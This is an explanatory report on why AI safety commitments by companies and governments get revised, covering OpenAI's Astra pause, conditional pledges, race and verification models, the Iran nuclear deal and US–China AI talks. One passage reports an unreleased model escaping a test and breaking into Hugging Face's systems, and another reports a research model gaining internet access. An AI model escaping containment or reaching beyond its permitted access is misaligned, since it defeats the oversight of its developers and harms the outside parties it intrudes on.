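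On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

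To keep its promise, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. On 28 August it restarted the large run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

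Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt further development". Some work on Astra continued throughout, and only three weeks passed between the first warning and the restart. But on 7 August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and the 2025 text let it resume as soon as it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the remedy. The promise probably had some effect, since a company that did not care about its policy would be unlikely to have announced the problem.

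Fear of accidents may explain as much of the delay. Weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to this incident. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had not labelled either model Critical, so both pauses went beyond what that part of its policy required.

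Eleven days after the Critical clause first came into play, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, explaining to Axios and others that its rules had to cover training as well as release. The additions so far have mostly been stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should write structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. There are also doubts about who will do the work. The 2023 framework assigned it to a Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

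### Promises that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. In September 2025, it added new risks to the framework, including models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. Google had also withdrawn a pledge in February 2025 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made after employees protested against a military project in 2018. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it withdrew the pledge.

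All three companies now make some of their restraint depend on others.

| Company | Since | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt them either |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own requirements |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | No rival is close to a highly capable model, or all such rivals can show strong safeguards | It will delay development if its own safeguards fall short |

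OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its commitments only if it confirms that the danger has really changed, says publicly that it is making an adjustment, judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards at the more protective level. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its three August and September statements about Astra.

The Anthropic version is weaker because it calls for restraint only when a condition is met. If neither company learns anything about its rivals, OpenAI's requirements still stand, but Anthropic has made no promise to delay. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals with highly capable models, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of giving strong evidence of good safeguards. All four will do so only 41 percent of the time, and in the other cases Anthropic may proceed. It says it would still strongly consider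 a pause, and since April 2026 its policy has stated that it is free to pause whenever it likes, but any company is free to do that.

Conditional promises can also encourage caution. A developer that knows its rivals will match its safeguards loses less by adopting them, as in the example where stopping together means a loss of 10 and stopping alone means a loss of 40. Anthropic hopes its clauses will help avoid a race to the bottom. This works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

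### The case for letting companies revise

The companies' early thresholds were guesses. In 2023 OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative", and Anthropic left its higher safety levels undefined because nobody knew what the models would be like. A company that had stuck to its 2023 tests would have measured the wrong things on a schedule that made the tests worse. Wildeford argues that companies should try out safety practices voluntarily before legislators make them law. He warns that badly designed rules can do lasting damage, citing America's environmental review law, whose paperwork has delayed clean energy projects for years.

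Rigid rules might also stop companies from promising anything. In the example above, the promise was worth making because the expected cost was 8 and the goodwill was worth 10. If the company had seen a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the expected cost would have been 12, and the company would not have made the promise without a right to revise it. Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, accept a version of this argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concluding that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

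A company's safety promise earns goodwill only if people believe it. If regulators and recruits expect the company to revise its policy as soon as the policy becomes burdensome, they have no reason to reward it for promising. A company therefore cannot have both complete freedom to revise and the full benefit of having promised. Companies also sometimes use ignorance to justify more than it supports. Ignorance about tests is a good reason to change the tests, but learning that the tests are ambiguous is not evidence that a pause is less necessary. Anthropic's 2024 revision mostly changed the tests, while its 2026 revision changed what the company would do when the tests came back positive.

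Wildeford adds that AI may move too fast for the usual route from voluntary practice to law. Airlines had decades to turn their own safety standards into regulation. Dam builders could learn from collapses that killed dozens of people, but a failure of advanced AI might be too large for anyone to learn from it.

### How well companies have kept their pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models before release and to protect model weights. Nine more companies signed over the following year. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using a detailed rubric and only information each company had made public. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights the average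 was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, and security teams have good reasons not to disclose their measures. The study is therefore a better measure of what outsiders can verify than of what companies do. The difference matters little to a counterparty, since it can't rely on safeguards it can't check.

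Companies are more likely to keep promises that are easy to check and have a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, along with updates from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The pledge let each company decide how demanding its framework would be.

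Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance and, in October 2024, listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some tests without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to show that one set of tests had the promised safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair. It responded to three of them by changing the policy, and promised to change its practice only for the missing techniques, by tracking such gaps.

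### When pledges work in theory

None of these pledges carried a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what a penalty would change, using a model of two developers racing for a prize B. At every step, each developer acts either safely, at a small cost and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a higher speed s. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they tie. A developer that acted unsafely loses everything with probability d.

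Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − d. As a pair they gain from haste if s(1 − d) is above 1. A single developer that has no idea what its rival will do reasons differently. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, both multiplied by s(1 − d). Leaving out the small costs and income at each step, being safe is the better bet only if 1/2 is more than 3/2 × s(1 − d). The two interests therefore conflict when

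1 − 1/s < d < 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, and the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each has an incentive to cut corners. Below 33 percent, both are better off cutting corners, and above 78 percent, even a selfish developer chooses to be safe.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. If one side breaks it, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty. But the most effective pledgers, which are safe with other pledgers and punish those that break the pledge, act unsafely towards anyone who refuses, so a developer can't exploit their caution by refusing. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever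 strategy earns most.

When the risk was low, developers that openly declined to pledge took over. In the lower part of the conflict range, pledgers that punished cheats took over, and above that most developers were safe without needing a pledge. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had pledged, gave worse results. If punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher, it suppressed haste even where haste was better for both developers. The results were similar when an outside institution punished developers. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers pledged and then cheated.

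Considering only what is better for both developers leaves out everyone else, because in the model a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If each disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize was worth, haste would be best overall only when the risk was below about 17 percent, instead of 33 percent. A government worried about engineered pandemics would want to punish unsafe developers whether or not they had made a pledge.

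Developers in the model also cannot revise a pledge halfway through the race. They either keep it or break it, and their partners can see which. A real company can change the text to match its conduct, which leaves nothing to punish. Its pledge then works like an unpunished pledge in the model, which attracts cheats. Real rivals also have no obvious way to slow each other down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, and Wildeford also counts on public anger and the threat of government action, but points out that both depend on people paying attention.

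### Regulators, rivals and customers

Governments have become less dependent on company promises by testing models themselves and passing binding laws, but mostly before companies made the revisions that might have prompted this. Britain set up its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, two months after Anthropic's first safety policy. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice cannot be responses to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, because the post announcing the rewrite already listed them.

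Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped shape these laws. Wildeford describes this as the normal course of regulation, in which companies try out a practice, it becomes standard, and legislators make it compulsory. On this account, governments became more independent mainly because the companies' promises were useful, and only slightly because of distrust. Distrust may still have affected how strict the laws became, but a legislator who never trusted the companies would have voted the same way.

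Laws do not end the reliance on voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its legal duties, explains that the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers practices beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Companies can generally still withdraw promises that go beyond their legal duties.

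Government testers depend on the companies too. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The test let a government check a company's claim about its own model, but the institute needed OpenAI's help to run it with the model's safeguards off. European officials are in a stronger position because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

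In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release, which would make governments less dependent on companies' word. One would expect companies to resist this if they gained by keeping regulators dependent. OpenAI may support it because public testing would also bind its rivals, so each company would lose less ground by being cautious.

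Rivals show independence by giving up restraint that they had made conditional on others. Google DeepMind retreated from such restraint in February 2025, OpenAI in April and Anthropic ten months later. The reasons the companies gave do not support the idea that each retreat prompted the next, though the order of events fits it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". It was acting on an expectation about its rivals, as the buyer in the running example does when it builds before any cut-off. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse, but when OpenAI announced its own rewrite six months later, it cited Astra and the Hugging Face breach. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for all the leading developers,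 which suggests the company had not given up on restraint by others.

Ordinary customers have less reason to react when a company weakens its safety policy, since this rarely makes the product worse for them. Stricter safeguards can disrupt their work, however. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent link to cybersecurity, and that an interrupted task would simply end if it came from software connected directly to the model. A business whose overnight job stops this way has a practical reason to sign up with a second supplier.

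### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

The best-known case of a customer rejecting a supplier's rules also involved rules the customer found too strict. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials objected to a private company restricting the armed forces' lawful use of a tool they had bought.

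Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's two limits had not changed and the company was promising to keep them, so volatility does not explain its break with the Pentagon. The Pentagon was objecting to a refusal that was steady and credible. Even so, part of its concern was hold-up. A commander who has built a model into an operation depends on the supplier, like the newspaper publisher with one printing press, and the supplier's view of what counts as surveillance could matter at a critical moment.

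The department could refuse Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons because it already had other suppliers. In mid-2025, before the dispute began, it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This gave Anthropic little leverage, although the department still had to replace a model that its staff were using. The department left because of these limits, which Anthropic kept in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause alone.

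## International agreements on AI

If two states agree to stop training more powerful AI and one withdraws, the other can only resume its own work. Independence here therefore means keeping a national frontier programme, or the chips and researchers needed to restart one. A state that expects its partner to withdraw has reason to keep more of that capacity than the agreement allows, and the partner may take this as a sign that the state plans to cheat. No states have yet agreed to such a limit, so the evidence comes from theory and from treaties on other subjects.

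### Why states may reject a deal that would help both

War is costly, so two states that could foresee its likely outcome should both prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave reasons why states sometimes fight anyway. One is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because no higher authority would enforce the promise.

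Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner gets the full value from that year onward. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. If it waits, next year the rising state will offer it only what it could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Even if it received the full 100 this year, waiting would give it only 110 in total, so it fights now.

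If the rising state also promised 40 next year, both states would do better than if they fought. The declining state would get 140 instead of 130, and the rising state 60 instead of 50. But when next year came, the rising state would have no reason to give more than 10.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different explanations of war all describe a commitment problem, and that bargaining breaks down when a large shift in power happens quickly. Many people expect advanced AI to cause such a shift. A state that fears falling behind may then prefer to race, sabotage its rival or even attack, although a deal would leave both sides better off.

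### When inspection exposes the state it reassures others about

States could try to replace trust with inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that inspection often fails because it has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it helps the other side attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection does both. After the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors' knowledge of its sites would help the United States bomb them. The paper also examines the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

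AI agreements pose a similar problem, because an inspector who confirms that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn where a country's computing power is and what its armed forces use it for. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that outsiders would have to verify both that known systems lack dangerous abilities and that no secret systems exist. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Inspectors could also pass on a laboratory's research methods, which would help a rival catch up.

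### How a pause could expire

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models a 36-month pause between a leading state and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop research that makes models more capable but continue safety research. The paper tests proposals such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and resume in 2040.

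In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's progress. At first, diffusion provides 81 percent of its progress. After the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. The leader has those twelve months to notice a secret restart and respond.

This window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both states keep adding chips. The paper assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that secretly restarts one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that restarts after two years needs only 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two states' models has not changed.

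The next step is to ask whether cheating pays. The paper assigns each state a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other state restarts and both get 1.0. With a chance q of being caught, cheating does not pay if

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5, which means q ≥ 0.32.

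Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and m must be at least 0.383/w to deter cheating. Inspection costs each state 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. Both limits can be met only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. The follower's window falls below that 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the states will not support enough inspection to deter cheating, although neither has changed its aims.

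| Scenario | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do equal safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot start |

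(In the second row, the date is the end of the period the model covers. After that, the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up.)

The last row matters most for the United States and China if their programmes become more alike. A follower with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. If inspection cost half as much as assumed, such an agreement could at least begin.

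A state that discovers cheating on an agreement to pause AI development restarts its own, because it would rather race than wait, and this threat deters cheating. A state that had sold its chips and dismissed its researchers could not make this threat. Some independence therefore sustains the agreement, whereas a customer's substitute only reduces its supplier's leverage. But keeping chips also lets a state restart secretly in less time.

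The threat can also fail to be believable if racing is too dangerous. By the paper's estimates, a race in its scenario carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than join one. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

These dates are not forecasts, because the payoffs and the cost of inspection are invented. Even at the point where cheating is no longer worthwhile, a state that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic loss, although in its main scenario the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. It leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, which would raise the cost of inspection, and the prospect of repeated renewals, which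 might make cooperation easier. The conclusion that the window shrinks depends on fewer assumptions, because it follows from the growth in computing power. An agreement that also limited chip stocks would slow the shrinking, but it would rule out other uses of those chips.

### Restraint without a binding promise

In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Katzke and Futerman question whether a rational state would want to cheat at all. They argue that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who urge the United States to race assume, then rivals know it too. Racing would then raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy at home.

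If those dangers are large enough, each state prefers joint restraint even to winning the race. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, a state races only because it fears that the other will. Reliable verification can remove that fear without a binding promise.

The payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* depend heavily on the estimated danger. The paper assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when one state advances alone, which makes successful cheating worth 3.2. At 34 percent, cheating is worth 2.5, the same as complying, and above that neither state wants to cheat. Mutual racing remains stable even then, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

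However, governments might disagree about whether the danger is above or below that line, and an election or new advisers could move one government's estimate across it. Verification can show what a rival is doing today, but not what its next leader will think of the risks. A state worried about this would want to keep some capacity to restart, even in a trust dilemma.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

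Patell and Guest start from the opposite case, in which nobody pauses and the United States may get powerful AI well before its rivals. Other governments might fear that the United States would use its lead to threaten their survival, and might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could convince these governments that it would not, in order to protect the United States from such a war. They point out that during the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning.

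Two obstacles could make rivals doubt a country's promises about AI. The first, the power shift problem, comes from Fearon. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second is that a country's intentions can change, because new officials take office or power changes the current ones, so rivals who trust the current president could still doubt the next one.

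A state could try to make its promise believable by accepting costs. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of cost | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the state breaks its word | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
| Paid at once, whatever happens later | Spending money to show good faith | An aggressive state would pay it too |
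| Paid later, whatever happens | Upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Paid at once and recovered through good conduct | Assets held in escrow | The sum may be too small to matter |

Costs that a state bears whether or not it keeps a commitment are a poor signal here, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. It would accept those costs, wait until it was dominant and then do as it liked. Escrow gives the state a reason to keep its commitment, but only if it would lose more than it could gain by breaking it.

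A stronger option is for the United States to build AI systems that lack certain military abilities or that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a system that did might still help design a successor that would not. General scientific research by a harmless system could also lead to weapons. An easier step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents developers publish to describe how they want their models to behave. Since a developer can rewrite such a document, it is a weak signal unless some institution makes it hard to change.

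Rivals may not need that much reassurance, because they are also unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would risk war if it saw more than a 25 percent chance of a threat to its survival. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it, the overall chance of the threat is 15 percent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the chance would be 60 percent, and the United States would have to offer far more reassurance. This is a sound reason to take modest measures early, though they would lose much of their value as an American lead became more certain.

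### What Iran built after the United States withdrew

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a well-documented case of a powerful state leaving an arms agreement while its partner was complying. Iran had agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (weapons need about 90 percent), stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, and run about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them, so it kept the option of expanding enrichment if the deal failed.

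Iran knew the American commitment was reversible. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators told its leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, while European governments tried without much success to preserve its trade, and then began to exceed them.

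| Date | Iran's enrichment |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds 300 kilograms and 3.67 percent |
| January 2021 | Begins enriching to 20 percent |
| April 2021 | Begins enriching to 60 percent |
| June 2025 | Holds about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further |

In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the time Iran needed to produce material for one bomb at about twelve days.

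The order of events suggests that Iran would not have expanded its nuclear programme this far if the United States had stayed, but it does not show that distrust was the main reason. The withdrawal also brought harsh sanctions, and Iran may have wanted something to trade for their removal. Attacks on the programme also played a part. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran moved to 60 percent a few days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant.

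The effect on later bargaining is easier to see. The withdrawal made a second agreement harder to reach but did not end negotiations. When talks resumed in Vienna in 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again, and the Biden administration said it could not bind its successors. The talks broke down in 2022, partly over this and partly over other disputes, including an investigation of old nuclear sites. Iran nevertheless negotiated in 2025 with the president who had left the original deal. Those talks stopped in June, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

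### Whether withdrawal damages a state's reputation

Other states may trust a country less after it leaves a treaty, but the country often finds new partners quickly. Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore five weeks after the United States left the Iran deal. In December 2001 Washington gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Russia responded by abandoning another arms treaty, START II, and Vladimir Putin later cited the American exit when he unveiled new nuclear weapons. But the two countries signed a new agreement to cut their warheads in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect.

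States withdraw from treaties fairly often. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Many drew little attention, and a state that leaves a fisheries convention gives others little reason to doubt its commitments on missiles.

Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), a statistical study of historical alliances, found that leaders with a record of breaking commitments had more trouble forming new ones. Michaela Mattes's *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012) studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that partners of similar strength were more likely to add safeguards, such as closer military institutions, when one of them had a record of violations. The Iranian demand for guarantees fits this pattern, in which the partner still negotiates but asks for more.

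These studies cannot fully separate the effect of a damaged reputation from the effect of whatever caused the original breach, because a state whose interests have changed may both break alliances and want fewer of them. They also miss deals that nobody proposed because nobody expected them to last. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, a study of withdrawals from multilateral treaties, concludes that the harm is to the withdrawing state's relations with the states that stay in the treaty. If that is right, leaving an AI agreement would most damage a government's relations with its partners in that agreement, and a record of leaving other treaties would matter less.

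### The case for a planned way out

Much of the research on treaties treats some freedom to deviate as an advantage. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled two governments that agree to keep tariffs low but cannot predict the political pressure they will face. An escape clause lets either one raise tariffs temporarily if it accepts an agreed penalty. They found that such clauses make agreements more durable and easier to reach.

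Suppose each of two governments has a 10 percent chance every year of facing pressure strong enough to make it abandon the agreement. Without an escape clause, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent a year, so the agreement lasts about five years on average. With a clause, a government under pressure accepts a penalty, deviates temporarily and then returns to compliance. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage use of the clause in ordinary years but less harmful to the government than leaving altogether. In the model, the international institution has to confirm that the government has accepted the penalty but does not have to force it to do so.

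Flexibility also appears to encourage deeper commitments. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) found that states with domestic laws allowing anti-dumping duties, a common way to escape tariff promises, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and to accept tighter limits on their tariffs.

This research undermines the idea that any reversible commitment pushes partners toward independence. A buyer or treaty partner can plan around a deviation if it knows the conditions, price and duration. In 2018, by contrast, the United States left the Iran deal without using the deal's own procedure for restoring sanctions. When it tried to use that procedure in 2020, most members of the UN Security Council replied that it was no longer a party to the deal.

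However, escape clauses designed for tariffs would work poorly for frontier AI. A government can lower a tariff again and compensate the exporters it hurt, but it cannot undo a capability gain made during a six-month exemption. Two years into the pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes, six months would be enough for the follower to catch up. An AI agreement could more safely allow temporary exceptions to rules such as inspection schedules, or set a date when both sides may resume research. The paper suggests scheduling the restart earlier, or using a detection standard that tightens over time.

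### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have discussed how to warn each other about AI accidents but have not agreed to any limits on AI development. They held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round before the American administration changed. They resumed talks in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

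During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

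In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the November round was still due and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

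Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations alone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

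These commitments require little of either side. An outsider would find it very hard to check whether a person made a military decision or merely approved a machine's choice. Compliance with the incident channel is easier to check, since a government that learns of an accident from other sources will know it received no warning. But a warning also reveals to a rival what a country's models can do, so each side has a reason to stay silent about the most serious accidents. Patell and Guest regard this kind of diplomacy as weak evidence of intentions, because promises are easy to make, but useful for negotiating stronger commitments later and for noticing when a rival has stopped believing the existing ones.

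Neither country has slowed its frontier programme because of the talks, so a withdrawal would not yet undo any restraint. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must also settle the future of their tariff truce.

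## Why AI rules get rewritten, and what could hold them in place

Trump or Xi could abandon their understanding on military AI tomorrow and face almost no consequences. A government that withdraws a chip licence or a developer that rewrites its safety policy would face only slightly greater ones. How to make such commitments last depends on why they keep changing, since a remedy for commercial lobbying does little to restrain an official who can act by private letter. Any arrangement that makes a promise harder to break also takes some freedom away from whoever made it.

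### Ways to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a party can gain by giving up options. A negotiator with no authority to concede is harder to push than one who has it, and an army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it will not retreat. The other side does not have to trust anyone, because backing down is no longer possible.

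To remedy the problem in their flood-plain example, Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress write the rules of economic policy into law and let each change take effect only after two years. People would have time to adjust, so a government could not use a sudden change to exploit decisions they had already made.

Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) added hostages, meaning something valuable that a party hands over and loses if it breaks its word. The supplier in the running example, which promised to demand no more than 40 a year when it could take 80 for one year and 30 a year after that, needed a discount factor of at least 0.8 to keep its word. An official who might soon leave office had only 0.71. Suppose the supplier first deposits H with a neutral third party, which pays the money to the country after a breach. The supplier then keeps its promise if

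δ ≥ (40 − H)/(50 − H).

A deposit of 20 lowers the threshold to 0.67, so the same official would keep the promise. With a deposit of 40, even an official who cared only about the current year would gain nothing by breaking the promise. Williamson warned that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to seize it, so the best hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. Cash is useful to everyone, so in this example a neutral third party has to hold the deposit.

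A government can also hand a decision to a body that does not share its temptations. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a government can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. He also found that the banker should not care only about inflation, because such a banker would do nothing about a recession.

### Lost sales and the pressure to relax controls

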